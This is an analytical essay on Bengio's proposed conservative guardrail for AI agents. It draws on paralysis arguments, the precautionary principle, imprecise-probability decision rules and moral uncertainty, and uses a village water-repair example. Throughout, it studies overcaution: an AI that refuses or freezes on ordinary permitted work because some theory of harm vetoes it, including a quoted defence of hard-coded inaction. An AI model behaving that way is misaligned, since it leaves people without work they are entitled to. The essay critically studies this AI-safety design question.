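1. Everyday actions change who will be born. Driving to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A difference of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, and so which person comes to exist.
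2. Those new people affect others. An average American driver has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and three in every thousand accidents are fatal. Somebody will eventually die in a crash that would not have happened if you had stayed at home.
3. Other people will live because of the same trip, and you have no reason to expect more deaths than rescues, or the reverse.
4. On ordinary non-consequentialist views (views on which results are not all that matters), the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons for doing good, and also stronger than the reasons against allowing harm.
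5. So the deaths you will cause count for more than the lives you will save. If you stay still, you merely allow whatever happens, and there is no such imbalance.
6. These indirect effects eventually far outnumber the direct ones. You should therefore do as little as possible.

The first step is a matter of probability. MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an action has probably changed a conception once it has altered 700,000 days of people's lives, so a single drive might not be enough. (They assume one child per person. With a life of 80 years, or about 29,000 days, their figure looks more than 20 times too high, which if anything helps their case.)

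A small calculation shows why the last steps have such force. Suppose an action saves $b$ lives directly, and that it indirectly causes $N$ deaths and prevents $N$ others. If a death you cause weighs $k$ times as much as a life you save, the action's net value is

$$b + N - kN = b - (k-1)N.$$

Staying still scores zero if allowed deaths and allowed rescues weigh the same. With $k = 2$ and $N = 1{,}000$, you would have to save more than a thousand lives directly to justify getting up. Saving a child does not help much, because the child's life will have many more indirect effects.

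MacAskill and Mogensen regard the conclusion that we should sit still as absurd, and use it to challenge the principles in step 4. But the argument is a problem for the conservative rule even if those principles are false. The rule never counts benefits, so the problem arises even without giving harm special weight. If a theory counts every later death that would not have happened without the action, almost any action has a probability of harm close to one under that theory.

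### Which replies hold up?

The philosopher James Lenman, who wrote about this kind of ignorance in 2000, thinks we should ordinarily ignore effects that even an ideally conscientious person could not foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that nobody can draw the line in the right place. If we could ignore any outcome below a fixed probability, we could press a button for a small reward when its chance of killing people was just below that cutoff, whether it would kill one person or a million. They are right that no fixed cutoff can work, and the conservative rule has the same fault if it uses one threshold for harms of every size. But the button carries a known danger, whereas the shopper has no evidence that driving is more dangerous to later generations than staying at home.

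Another reply is that you do not do harm when the harm comes about through other people's free choices. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that an arms dealer who sells weapons to a brutal dictator is plainly involved in the killings that follow. They also consider the reply that the causal chain is too long and obscure for you to count as doing harm. They answer that if pressing a button on a box with millions of unknown mechanisms inside will leave a particular member of the audience dead, whoever presses it is a killer.

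Both answers have some merit, but the dealer and the button-presser know what will happen. The shopper doesn't, and the harm also passes through many other people's decisions. Even if each excuse fails alone, the combination might succeed. On the accident figures in step 2, a car dealer who sells to a thousand new drivers can expect about ten of them to have a fatal accident, but few people would say that the car dealer has killed anyone. The forum post *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* similarly argues that we might blame an arms trader, but we don't even consider blaming every supply chain that made a murder possible. When people decide what to do, they use a narrower notion of causing than the one in step 2. This seems to be the best reply, although nobody in the exchange says exactly what the narrower notion covers.

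Another reply is that the trip is fair to everyone beforehand, since no particular person can expect to be worse off because of it and the shopper is better off. MacAskill and Mogensen object with an example from Frances Kamm. A town considers buying an ambulance whose computer will run over a pedestrian whenever that is necessary to save a greater number of patients on board. Everyone's chances might improve, but they think it would still be wrong for the town to buy it. They may be right, but the case is special because the machine kills one visible person to save others. Ordinary ambulances also hit pedestrians occasionally, and towns accept that risk because everyone is safer with ambulances than without. So this reply also holds, at least when nobody will have to choose a victim later.

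The non-identity problem does less to limit how many people you can harm. On the comparative account, you cannot make people worse off if they would not otherwise have existed. But the drivers in step 2 also crash into people who would have existed anyway, and MacAskill and Mogensen expect it to take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone affected owes their existence to the action.

One could also deny that staying still avoids harm, because staying at home changes the future too. MacAskill and Mogensen say they are not fully confident about this, but they suspect that any substitute for stillness would be nearly as unappealing. This reply makes matters worse for the conservative rule, because the default action would fail along with all the others.

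Their own solution is to act for the sake of the very long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction. The expected benefits are then on the same scale as the indirect harms. But this permits only actions that serve that goal, so it would not permit mending an ordinary pipe, and it doesn't work under a rule that ignores benefits.

### Where the vetoes come from

The theory that counts every remote death is reasonable enough to take seriously and hard to dismiss with data. It is also short, and Bengio's system would have to consider it because people have written it down. Taken literally, the comparative account has a similar problem. In *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, Peet and Pitcovski (2022) argue that if physics is chancy, the standard way of working out what would otherwise have happened leaves the value of any event indeterminate, anywhere from terribly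 harmful to highly beneficial. They think the account can avoid this only by ignoring atypical scenarios.

The corresponding repair for the conservative rule is to test how much an action raises anyone's risk of serious harm, instead of whether some death will eventually follow from it. Bengio's most recent guardrail uses much the same test. Under this test, unforeseeable deaths and rescues roughly cancel out, so the trip to the supermarket is allowed. But the repair works only if every theory in the set measures harm this way, so the designers must exclude the other theories in advance, even though no evidence refutes them.

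This makes premise 5 true of the mainstream accounts if "harm" has no limits on size, baseline or remoteness. An agent will do almost nothing if it refuses to cause even a sore tooth, counts any result short of the best possible as a harm, or holds itself responsible for every remote consequence of its actions. But direct conflict between the accounts explains little of this paralysis. Once the designers have fixed those limits, the remaining disagreements concern second killers, unconceived children and other cases that an agent repairing pipes will seldom meet. The objection then needs more unusual theories to block ordinary work, such as the one on which any lasting change to the surroundings is a harm.

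Setting the limits requires some knowledge of harm, but much less than a complete account. The limit on size is probably the easiest to set, since people broadly agree that death matters more than a missed job. The baseline is harder because the two medical definitions differ most over untreated patients. The harm of leaving them alone is zero under one definition and 46 per cent under the other.

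## What can the rule do when inaction is harmful too?

The conservative rule usually falls back on doing nothing, which can also be harmful, as the untreated patients show. The trolley problem is the standard example. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and an agent can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. In the 2024 online discussion of Bengio's proposal, one participant objected that the proposed AI could never pull the lever. The rule forbids pulling it because that would kill someone, even though five people will die if the AI does nothing.

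The village with unsafe water has a similar problem, since waiting has a 0.40 probability of harm under T1 (injury). Designers can apply the rule to inaction as to any other action, exempt inaction, or count only the harm an action adds to some baseline.

### Judging or exempting inaction

If the rule applies to waiting as it does to the other options, it forbids all four of the village's options. The agent cannot obey such a rule, because if it does none of the other three, it is waiting. So inaction gets special treatment in practice, whether or not anybody intended it. If the designers exempt inaction explicitly, they at least make that decision themselves.

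With the exemption, the agent waits, and it would still wait if the probability of harm from waiting were 0.99. The argument that the rule is safe doesn't cover this case, because it applies only to actions that pass the rule's test, and waiting is exempt from the test. If T1 is true, an agent that follows its rule perfectly exposes the villagers to 20 times the risk they would face if it repaired the pipes.

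An AI safety researcher defended this kind of exemption in an online discussion in 2021. Designers would write into the source code that the system does nothing whenever every option looks bad; the researcher didn't expect a highly capable AI to treat inaction as special on its own. The researcher chose inaction because a system that does nothing will definitely not cause an irreversible global catastrophe. It might let a train crash, but that is an everyday danger, and people can avoid it by not letting the system drive trains. Simpler software can drive them (self-driving trains existed in the 1960s), and people can keep running the electricity grid until cautious AI systems have helped them find a better arrangement. The researcher was more worried about the obvious alternative, telling an AI to minimise harm. If "harm" means death and injury, such an AI might lock everyone in padded underground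 bunkers.

Another participant asked what people would need a highly capable AI for if simpler software could do the urgent jobs. This participant thought the AI's most important task would be keeping people alive for as long as possible, which means acting quickly in situations where every choice harms someone. In the 2024 discussion, a participant who mostly accepted the case for a cautious AI that sometimes freezes still thought it could go wrong in a world where AI already ran many things.

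This last worry seems right. The agent's inaction leaves the village as it was if the agent has never run the pumps, but might stop the water altogether if it does run them. The claim that inaction causes no catastrophe holds only as long as people can manage without the agent. This limit matters more now than when Bengio first made his proposal. The interviewer Rob Wiblin reports that Bengio has extended the design and believes that the same honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees.

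Designers can make the exemption safer by choosing a default action that is better than doing nothing. Many trains brake automatically if the driver lets go of a handle, and a pump controller could hand over to a simple timer. An aeroplane in flight has no fallback as good as stopping. So to use the exemption, designers must know a tolerable fallback for each thing the agent controls. This requires some knowledge of harm, but only about one action per machine, and engineers already have it for many machines. They don't have it for the village, where the obvious fallback is to wait.

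### Counting only added harm

The participant who raised the trolley objection also suggested a repair, which was to compare the wellbeing of the whole world with and without the AI's intervention. A simple version for the conservative rule is to calculate

$$\Delta(a, \tau) = P(\text{harm} \mid a, \tau) - P(\text{harm} \mid b, \tau),$$

where $b$ is the baseline, and to reject an action if $\Delta$ is above the threshold on any plausible theory.

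A big advantage of this repair is that theories on which harm will happen anyway no longer rule out actions. On the theory that everything is harmful, the probability of harm is one for every action, but it is also one for the baseline, so no action raises it.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a more realistic case from Sven Ove Hansson. A lake is dying for reasons nobody fully understands. People can add iron acetate, which would do some harm to the animals that drink there, or they can do nothing. One scientific opinion is that the iron will save the lake, another is that the lake will recover by itself, and a third is that it will die whatever anyone does. If only the lake's death counts as major harm, the third opinion alone is enough for the original rule to reject both options. If the rule instead compares each option with doing nothing,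 adding iron passes, because it doesn't make the lake's death more likely on any of the three opinions. Doing nothing also passes, since it can't be worse than itself. The rule now allows the agent to add the iron, but the agent needs some other reason to do it.

The choice of baseline can also reverse the verdict. Suppose the village had a plumber before the agent arrived, and the plumber would have repaired the pipes by now, with the same risks as the agent. The threshold is still 0.05.

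| Baseline | Harm in the baseline (T1, T2, T3) | What the rule allows |
|---|---|---|
| The present state, with everyone's condition as it is today | 0, 0, 0 | nothing |
| The world if the agent stops now | 0.40, 0.05, 0 | waiting |
| The world without the agent, if nobody else would have acted | 0.40, 0.05, 0 | waiting |
| The world without the agent, if the plumber would have repaired the pipes | 0.02, 0.03, 0.25 | repairing the pipes |

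If the baseline is the present state, any new illness counts as added harm, so the original figures don't change and every option fails. If the baseline is the world where the agent stops now, waiting adds no harm by definition, while repair still fails on T3 (lasting change), where it adds 0.25. The participant who suggested this comparison expected that it would still bias an uncertain AI towards inaction, even when acting would clearly do less harm on average. But if the plumber would have dug the trench anyway, the repair no longer fails on T3, and waiting fails because it adds 0.38 under T1.

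The designers must also decide whether harm avoided for some people can cancel harm done to others, because the rule's verdict in the trolley case depends on it. If harm means that somebody dies, harm is certain whether or not the agent pulls the lever, so pulling it adds no harm and the rule allows it. But if a theory compares outcomes person by person, as the formula by Richens and colleagues does, pulling the lever makes the one person on the side track worse off, so the rule forbids it.

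Baselines can also shift while the agent works. Suppose it has turned off the village's water to open up the pipes. Stopping now would leave people with no water, so almost any way of carrying on looks harmless by comparison. That comparison is sensible halfway through a repair, but it also lets an agent excuse a risky action by pointing to a bad situation it created. The world without the agent is a better baseline here because the agent's own mistakes don't change it. But once the agent has run the waterworks for ten years, nobody can say with much confidence what the villagers would have done without it.

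To use a baseline, the agent has to predict what would otherwise happen, which is a factual question it can often answer. The designers also have to know which comparison matters, and serious accounts of harm disagree about that. Requiring the agent to avoid harm under every plausible baseline doesn't help, because the first baseline in the table already blocks all four options. So the second half of the dilemma returns in a limited form, since the designers must settle one of the most disputed parts of a theory of harm in advance, even though they don't need a complete theory.

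### The same problem in public policy

Governments have faced this problem for decades with the precautionary principle, often summarised as "better safe than sorry". German environmental policy adopted a forerunner in the mid-1970s, and according to *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003), variations appear in at least 14 international documents.

Versions of the precautionary principle differ a great deal. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread Statement of 1998, from a meeting of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity. The philosopher Neil Manson complained in 2002 about this lack of uniformity. Steel notes in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*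 that Manson and others split the principle into a condition about harm, a condition about knowledge and a proposed remedy.

The conservative rule has the same parts. The theories define what counts as harm, the plausible set and the threshold determine how much evidence is needed, and the remedy is always to reject the action. Each part can vary separately, so an objection to one version of the principle may not apply to another.

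Sunstein criticises a strong version of the precautionary principle, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. The risk must have a little scientific plausibility, much as Bengio's theories have to fit the data. Sunstein argues that this version is paralysing because it forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between. He does not object to weak versions like the one in the Rio Declaration.

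One of Sunstein's examples concerns arsenic in American drinking water. The limit had been 50 parts per billion, and regulators proposed cutting it to 10. In the worst case, keeping the old limit might kill more than 100 people a year, so the principle forbids keeping it. But the new limit would cost more than 200 million dollars a year and might save as few as five lives. It could also harm people. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency feared that the expense would close some local water systems and drive people to private wells with even more arsenic. Sunstein also cites disputed estimates that regulation causes one death for every 7.25 million or 15 million dollars spent, because it makes people poorer. On those estimates, spending 200 million dollars would cause between 13 and 28 deaths. He doesn't endorse either figure, but the strong principle applies to any plausible risk,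 so it forbids the new limit too.

These numbers could still help a regulator. If the old limit leads to 100 deaths, tightening it looks worthwhile even on the more pessimistic estimate of what the spending does, but if it leads to only five, tightening it may do more harm than good. The strong principle treats both cases the same way because it depends only on whether each option carries a plausible risk. The conservative rule similarly takes no account of how far an option exceeds the threshold.

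Many people think the principle gives clear advice, which is puzzling if it forbids everything. Sunstein explains this partly by loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one values an equal gain. People notice the damage a new crop or drug might do and overlook the lives it might save. Many also believe that nature is basically benign. In effect, they are using the present or natural state as an unstated baseline. That baseline isn't always a good one. In figures Sunstein cites for England, human sources account for only 25 of the 1,265 annual cancer deaths from ionising radiation.

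Some defenders explicitly give inaction special standing, arguing that the duty not to do harm is stronger than the duty to do good. Steel replies that this won't justify regulation, because passing a regulation is also an action and can do harm. A factory's inaction means not using a suspect chemical, while the regulator's means letting the factory use it. An exemption for inaction therefore supports a ban if it applies to the factory but counts against one if it applies to the regulator. The designers of a guardrail also have to choose whose inaction to exempt when people ask an agent to stop a project already under way.

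Per Sandin offers a different defence, arguing that a precaution makes sense only in relation to a particular danger. Doctors give patients antibiotics before surgery as a precaution against infection, and in that context the spread of resistant bacteria is irrelevant. Steel objects that nothing justifies leaving out a plausible and serious harm of the proposed action itself. The village could allow pipe repair in the same way, by declaring that the present danger is illness and that T3 is about something else, but that would dismiss T3 without any evidence against it.

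### How strong is the charge of incoherence?

The economist Alan Randall thinks that Sunstein attacks a straw man. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Randall finds that Sunstein's argument tacitly assumes that any risk triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. But most formulations of the principle require a severe danger, and in many historical cases, such as asbestos, the risks were clearly unequal.

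The point about severe danger is good and resembles Bengio's restriction to major harm. But paralysis doesn't require equal risks. It only requires both options to exceed the trigger, as waiting in the village (0.40) and repair (0.25) both do. Steel makes much the same point against a proposal that the principle ignore any danger whose evidence falls below a fixed minimum. The precaution's side effects can also meet that minimum, and then the principle recommends both taking the precaution and not taking it. Randall's second point does show that a better rule could take the size of the risks into account. But it is difficult to do that without turning the rule into ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which Sunstein thinks amended versions increasingly resemble.

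Peterson (2006) makes a more formal attack in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*. He lists conditions that a reasonable decision rule should satisfy and proves in two theorems that no version of the principle satisfies them in decisions that may have fatal outcomes. A conflict of this kind can arise, for example, if a rule always prefers the option that is less likely to kill someone. It will then prefer a useless option with a risk of 0.100 to one with a risk of 0.101, however great the second option's benefit. Anyone who thinks that some benefit could make up for an extra risk of one in a thousand has to reject the rule. The conservative rule behaves the same way around its threshold.

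In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) disputes Peterson's conclusion. Peterson (2017) points out in his reply, *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, that Boyer-Kassem does not question the theorem's validity. Boyer-Kassem answered that nobody had yet shown the principle to be incoherent, and Stewart (2025) has since returned to the argument in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*. If the theorem is valid, the dispute must be about whether Peterson's conditions are reasonable and whether he has captured what the principle means.

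According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peterson assumes that people can list all the possible outcomes, rank them completely and at least compare their likelihoods. Randall answers that these are ideal conditions for ordinary risk management, whereas the precautionary principle is for situations that lack them. An agent with several theories of harm is partly in such a situation. The agent has definite probabilities under each theory, but the theories may rank the outcomes differently.

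This makes Peterson's result less threatening to the conservative rule than Sunstein's charge. Someone who adopts the rule has already decided not to accept a risk above the threshold in exchange for benefits, so they should expect the rule to violate a condition that requires such trades. Sunstein's objection is harder to dismiss because it relies on no outside standard of rationality, only on the fact that the rule forbids every option.

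### Narrower and more flexible versions

Stephen Gardiner avoids the paralysis by limiting the principle to special cases. His version uses maximin, which tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only if four conditions hold:

1. People have no reliable way of telling how likely the outcomes are.
2. They care relatively little about any gains beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
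3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

Buying insurance is an everyday example. When all the conditions hold, strict paralysis can't occur, because one option guarantees an acceptable result. The village case doesn't meet the conditions, since the probabilities are known. Even if they weren't, each option could lead to harm under at least one of the theories. Gardiner's version therefore can't be used to decide what to do about the village.

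Steel thinks this restriction makes the principle too easy. Many decision rules that normally give different answers give the same one in Gardiner's cases, so we can't use those cases to decide which rule to follow elsewhere. Critics also say that nobody needs a principle to recommend a cheap precaution that is certain to prevent a catastrophe. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that Gardiner's version captures people's intuitions about the central cases and claims that a few practices from navigation do so better.

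To apply Gardiner's conditions, people must already know which outcomes are unacceptable and which gains they can do without. Human extinction is unacceptable under almost every theory of harm. But the scar left by a trench beside a river may be unacceptable under T3 and hardly count under T1. The second half of the dilemma therefore barely affects Gardiner's version when the stakes are extreme, but it still applies to ordinary work.

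Steel's own interpretation keeps the principle general and lets people adjust its conditions to the case. It rests on a "meta-precautionary principle", that people facing a serious environmental threat should not put off acting just because the science is unsettled. This rules out decision procedures that uncertainty can paralyse. Steel adds proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the plausibility and severity of the threat, and defines it by two requirements. Consistency requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution does not also recommend against it. Efficiency requires choosing the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

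The village case shows how much these requirements can do. We treat ending the wait as the precaution and vary the threshold. The highest probability of harm under any theory is 0.25 for repair, 0.30 for treatment, 0.40 for waiting and 0.95 for the dam.

| Threshold | What passes | Is there a consistent case against waiting? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | nothing | no, because the rule forbids every alternative too |
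| 0.25 | repair | yes |
| 0.30 | repair and treatment | yes, and efficiency favours the cheaper one |
| 0.40 | repair, treatment and waiting | no, because the rule allows waiting |

The original threshold of 0.05 fails Steel's test because it rules out both waiting and every alternative. With a threshold of 0.25, the rule passes and the agent fixes the pipes, but the agent now accepts a risk of harm of up to 0.25.

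The designers could instead keep the threshold at 0.05 and count only injury as harm. Treatment and repair would then pass, while waiting and the dam would fail. This version keeps the risk of injury low but doesn't limit lasting changes to the river. Both versions are consistent, so the designers can't use consistency to choose between them. They can't use efficiency either without first deciding whether a scar on the riverbank counts as a loss. To choose sensibly, they need some idea of how much a lasting change matters compared with people falling ill, and the conservative rule doesn't include that comparison.

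## Does weighing the theories, instead of giving each a veto, solve the problem?

Under the conservative rule, T3 (lasting change) can stop the repair of the village's pipes even though its posterior is only 0.1. An obvious remedy is to go back to averaging, as in Bengio's 2023 scheme, and to reject an action only if its average probability of harm,

$$\bar h(a) = \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid D)\, P(\text{harm} \mid a, \tau),$$

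is above the threshold. For pipe repair, the average is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.046. Another remedy ignores the posteriors and picks the option whose worst case, the highest probability of harm under any theory, is smallest.

| Action | Average probability of harm | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the water | 0.096 | 0.30 |
| Repair the pipes | 0.046 | 0.25 |
| Dam the river | 0.425 | 0.95 |
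| Wait | 0.255 | 0.40 |

Repairing the pipes is the only option with an average below 0.05, and it also has the smallest worst case, so an agent following either remedy would repair them.

But if T3 is true, repair carries a 0.25 probability of harm, which is five times what the threshold permits. Averaging allows the repair only because it gives up the guarantee that made the conservative rule attractive. A weaker guarantee survives. The average can't be smaller than the true theory's own contribution to it, so

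$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, \tau^*) \le \frac{\bar h(a)}{P(\tau^* \mid D)}.$$

If the true theory has a posterior of 0.1, an action that just meets the 0.05 threshold could have a real risk of up to 0.5. If the true theory's posterior is 0.05 or less, the inequality sets no useful limit on the real risk.

Averaging has a good defence when the theories disagree about separate facts, such as whether a particular pipe will burst. If theories with a posterior of one in ten turn out to be true about one time in ten, then at most about 5 per cent of the agent's actions will do harm in the long run. This defence is much weaker for T3, because if a lasting change is a harm in one village, it is presumably a harm in every village. An agent that repairs the pipes in a thousand such villages should expect 20 harms if T1 (injury) is true, 30 if T2 (overriding agreement) is true and 250 if T3 is true. The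 weighted average is 46, which is not close to the number expected under any of the theories.

Averaging with a threshold can still lead to paralysis. If T3's posterior rose from 0.10 to 0.12, and T1 and T2 shrank in proportion, the average for repair would be just over 0.05 and every option would fail again. Choosing the option with the smallest worst case can't lead to paralysis because it has no threshold. For the same reason, it would accept an option with a worst case of 0.94 if all the others were at 0.95.

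### Four rules for a set of probabilities

Decision theorists have long studied agents with several probability assignments and no weights to put on them. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares the main rules for such agents. Here $M$ is the set of assignments, and $E_p[u(a)]$ is the expected value of an action $a$ under the assignment $p$. In the village, each theory supplies one assignment, and the value of an action is minus its probability of harm.

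Maximin, which Gardiner's version of the precautionary principle uses, picks the action that maximises

$$\min_{p \in M} E_p[u(a)].$$

Maximality removes an action only if some single alternative is better under every assignment. It keeps $a$ if

$$\text{there is no } b \text{ with } E_p[u(b)] > E_p[u(a)] \text{ for all } p \in M.$$

E-admissibility keeps every action that is best under at least one assignment, so it keeps $a$ if

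$$\text{for some } p \in M, \quad E_p[u(a)] \ge E_p[u(b)] \text{ for all } b.$$

The economist Truman Bewley proposed a rule that treats one option as special. His agent has a status quo $s$ and moves from it to $a$ only if

$$E_p[u(a)] > E_p[u(s)] \text{ for all } p \in M.$$

| Rule | What it allows in the village |
|---|---|
| Maximin | repair |
| Maximality | treatment, repair or waiting |
| E-admissibility | treatment, repair or waiting |
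| Bewley's rule, with waiting as the status quo | waiting |

Treatment is best under T1, repair under T2 and waiting under T3, so E-admissibility permits all three. It rules out the dam because repair is better than the dam under every theory.

With a finite list of options, maximin, maximality and E-admissibility always permit at least one. Troffaes points out that maximin usually selects a single option, even in complete ignorance, while maximality and E-admissibility permit more options as the agent's beliefs become less definite. A new theory can only add to the options that are best under some theory, but it can only shorten the conservative rule's list. Maximality and E-admissibility therefore avoid paralysis, but with enough theories they exclude very little.

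*Skeptical inferences in multi-label ranking with sets of probabilities* (2022) notes that both lists are guaranteed to contain the best option, whichever distribution in the set is the true one. But the agent still has to choose from a list that may also contain options that are wrong under the true theory. Waiting stays on the village's list although its probability of harm is 0.40 under T1.

Maximality and E-admissibility can also disagree. In an example from Troffaes, a coin has a probability of heads somewhere between 0.28 and 0.70. Three of the available bets are enough to show the difference:

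- one pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads
- one pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails
- one pays 2.35 either way.

Maximin picks the certain 2.35. Maximality also permits it, since neither of the other bets is better for every probability in the range. E-admissibility rejects it, because for each probability in the range, one of the other two has a higher expected payoff. An agent could instead choose at random, taking the tails bet 20 per cent of the time and the other uncertain bet 80 per cent of the time. The expected payoff is then 2.40 whichever way the coin lands, which is more than the 2.35 from maximin's choice.

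A bigger worry about maximin is that it ignores how likely the worst case is. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein 2024) discusses an example of Gardiner's in which option A leads to either $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin picks B, but A might be the better choice if it almost certainly leads to the $100 and B almost certainly leads to the slap. Sunstein adds that removing the worst case can impose large costs, sacrifice large benefits or create new risks whose probability nobody knows.

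### Keeping to the status quo

Bewley's rule still produces the milder form of paralysis. Repairing the pipes is better than waiting under T1 and T2 but worse under T3, so the agent waits. Without T3, the agent would repair them. Bewley's rule is also stricter than the added-harm rule, because it requires a change to be better under every theory, while the added-harm rule allows a small increase in harm. A theory on which everything is harmful doesn't affect the added-harm rule, but it is enough to make an agent following Bewley's rule wait forever, because no action is better than any other under that theory.

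Bewley first circulated the idea in 1986 to explain ordinary economic behaviour (*Knightian decision theory. Part I*, 2002). People who disagree seldom bet with each other, and investors often avoid opportunities they find hard to evaluate. Bewley drops the usual assumption that a person can compare any two options. The remaining assumptions give a set of probability distributions, and the person prefers one option to another only if every distribution favours it. This behaviour often seems sensible. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) gives the example of a doctor who might replace an established treatment with a new one only for good reasons.

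But the preference for the status quo doesn't follow from the uncertainty. Bewley calls it an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality, and says it would be equally rational to choose an option that the person cannot compare with the starting position. So someone who accepts his account of uncertainty does not have to accept the paralysis. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) describes another way to complete the same unanimity rule, using maximin whenever the experts disagree. In the village, where the theories disagree about whether repair is better than waiting, an agent that defaults to the status quo waits, while one that uses maximin repairs the pipes.

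Bewley's rule can also fail when the agent considers its choices one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* presents a version of a case by Adam Elga. Somebody offers you two bets on a coin you know nothing about. One loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Taking both gives you a certain gain of 5. But each bet alone has a negative expected value under some probability of heads, so an agent that follows Bewley's rule for each bet separately refuses both. A guardrail that checks single actions can make a similar mistake. It might reject digging a trench because of the scar, although replanting the bank afterwards would leave none.

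Elga concluded from such cases that rational people need precise probabilities. But other philosophers found a decision rule for sets of probabilities that forbids refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. The case therefore counts more against considering the bets separately than against sets of probabilities.

### Why a wide set may never narrow

An agent might hope to start with a very wide set of probabilities and let the evidence narrow it. Suppose there are two rival hypotheses, $H_1$ and $H_2$, and that the evidence $E$ has probability $p_1$ under $H_1$ and $p_2$ under $H_2$. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows, each prior $p(H_1)$ in the set then turns into

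$$p(H_1 \mid E) = \frac{p_1\, p(H_1)}{p_2 + (p_1 - p_2)\, p(H_1)}.$$

If the evidence is 1,000 times more likely under $H_1$, a prior of 0.5 in $H_1$ becomes 0.999, but a prior of 0.001 becomes only about 0.5, and a prior of one in a million becomes about 0.001. If the set contains every prior from 0 to 1, it still contains every probability from 0 to 1 after updating. Stronger evidence doesn't help, because the set always contains a prior low enough to offset it. Philosophers call this belief inertia. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) proves that the standard way of updating a set can never narrow such a range. It also discusses dilation, in which the range becomes wider whatever the agent observes.

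If the priors range only from 0.01 to 0.99, the same evidence raises all of them above 0.9. The problem therefore didn't trouble the statistician Peter Walley, who thought that complete ignorance was a trivial state of little practical use and that an agent could still learn from a set of priors close to it. But *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) shows that even near-ignorance can prevent learning when the agent can't observe the thing it wants to know about. This is often the case with harm, as when the agent can observe a scar on the riverbank but not whether the scar is a harm.

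Philosophers still disagree about how serious the problem is. Vallinder argues in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that it affects almost all the beliefs of an agent that starts with every probability assignment compatible with its evidence. To avoid it, the agent has to make a largely subjective choice about which assignments to include. In *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, Moss (2020) proposes constraints on the set of assignments as a whole. Bradley (2022) argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that a large class of sets doesn't have the problem. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, adds the worry that an agent's beliefs could depend on whether it thought of a possibility before or after seeing the evidence.

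Bengio's agent avoids belief inertia because it has a single prior, which favours short theories. It can learn from evidence about the facts, but the weight it gives each theory of harm depends partly on the theory's length, and a correct account of harm might well be long.

### Comparing harms between theories

The village's averages include a comparison that is easy to miss. They count a lasting scar under T3 as exactly as bad as an injury under T1, since both are simply "harm". Many philosophers who write about moral uncertainty want the agent to take the size of the stakes into account as well. On their proposal, the agent maximises expected choiceworthiness,

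$$EC(a) = \sum_\tau P(\tau)\, C_\tau(a),$$

where $C_\tau(a)$ is how strongly the theory $\tau$ favours or opposes the action. This is expected value with moral theories in the place of possible outcomes.

To use the formula, the agent must put all the theories on one scale. Suppose a lasting change under T3 is $k$ times as bad as an injury under T1, and an overridden agreement under T2 is as bad as an injury. The expected loss from repair is then 0.021 + 0.025$k$, while the expected loss from waiting stays at 0.255, so repair is better only if $k$ is below about 9.4. The agent can't get $k$ from any of the theories, because scars don't count as harm under T1 and illness doesn't count as harm under T3. The posteriors don't provide it either, because they measure how plausible each theory is, not how much is at stake if it is true.

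One proposed solution is to rescale each theory so that its best and worst options are one unit apart. In the village, repair then has an average loss of 0.04 relative to the best option under each theory, compared with 0.61 for waiting. But removing the dam from the list raises repair's average loss to 0.10, although nothing about repair has changed. The dam was the worst option under T3, so removing it narrows T3's range, and rescaling then increases the losses T3 assigns to the other options. Repair is still the best option here, but in a closer case, adding or removing an option that nobody wants could reverse the decision.

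Weighing the theories therefore still requires an agent to know something about harm in advance. Instead of deciding which theories to admit, the agent must decide how to compare the harms they identify, and evidence doesn't settle either question.

### When a very improbable theory decides

Once the size of the stakes counts, a theory with a tiny credence (the probability an agent gives to it) can outweigh all the others. Suppose an action brings a benefit of 100 units according to theories with a total credence of 0.999, and a loss of a million units according to one theory with a credence of 0.001. Its expected value is

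$$0.999 \times 100 - 0.001 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 99.9 - 1{,}000 = -900.1.$$

So the agent refuses. It would accept only if its credence in the alarming theory were below about one in 10,000, and even then, a version of the theory that predicted a loss of a billion would stop it. Bengio's preference for short theories offers little protection, because changing "million" to "billion" barely lengthens a theory but makes the predicted loss a thousand times larger. If, for almost every useful action, one such theory predicts a huge loss, weighing the theories leads to the same paralysis as giving each a veto.

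The same calculation can also require the agent to act. If another theory with a credence of 0.001 predicts that refusing will cause two million units of harm, the agent should act. Its decisions then depend on which extreme theories it has happened to consider, and on small differences between credences that nobody can estimate well.

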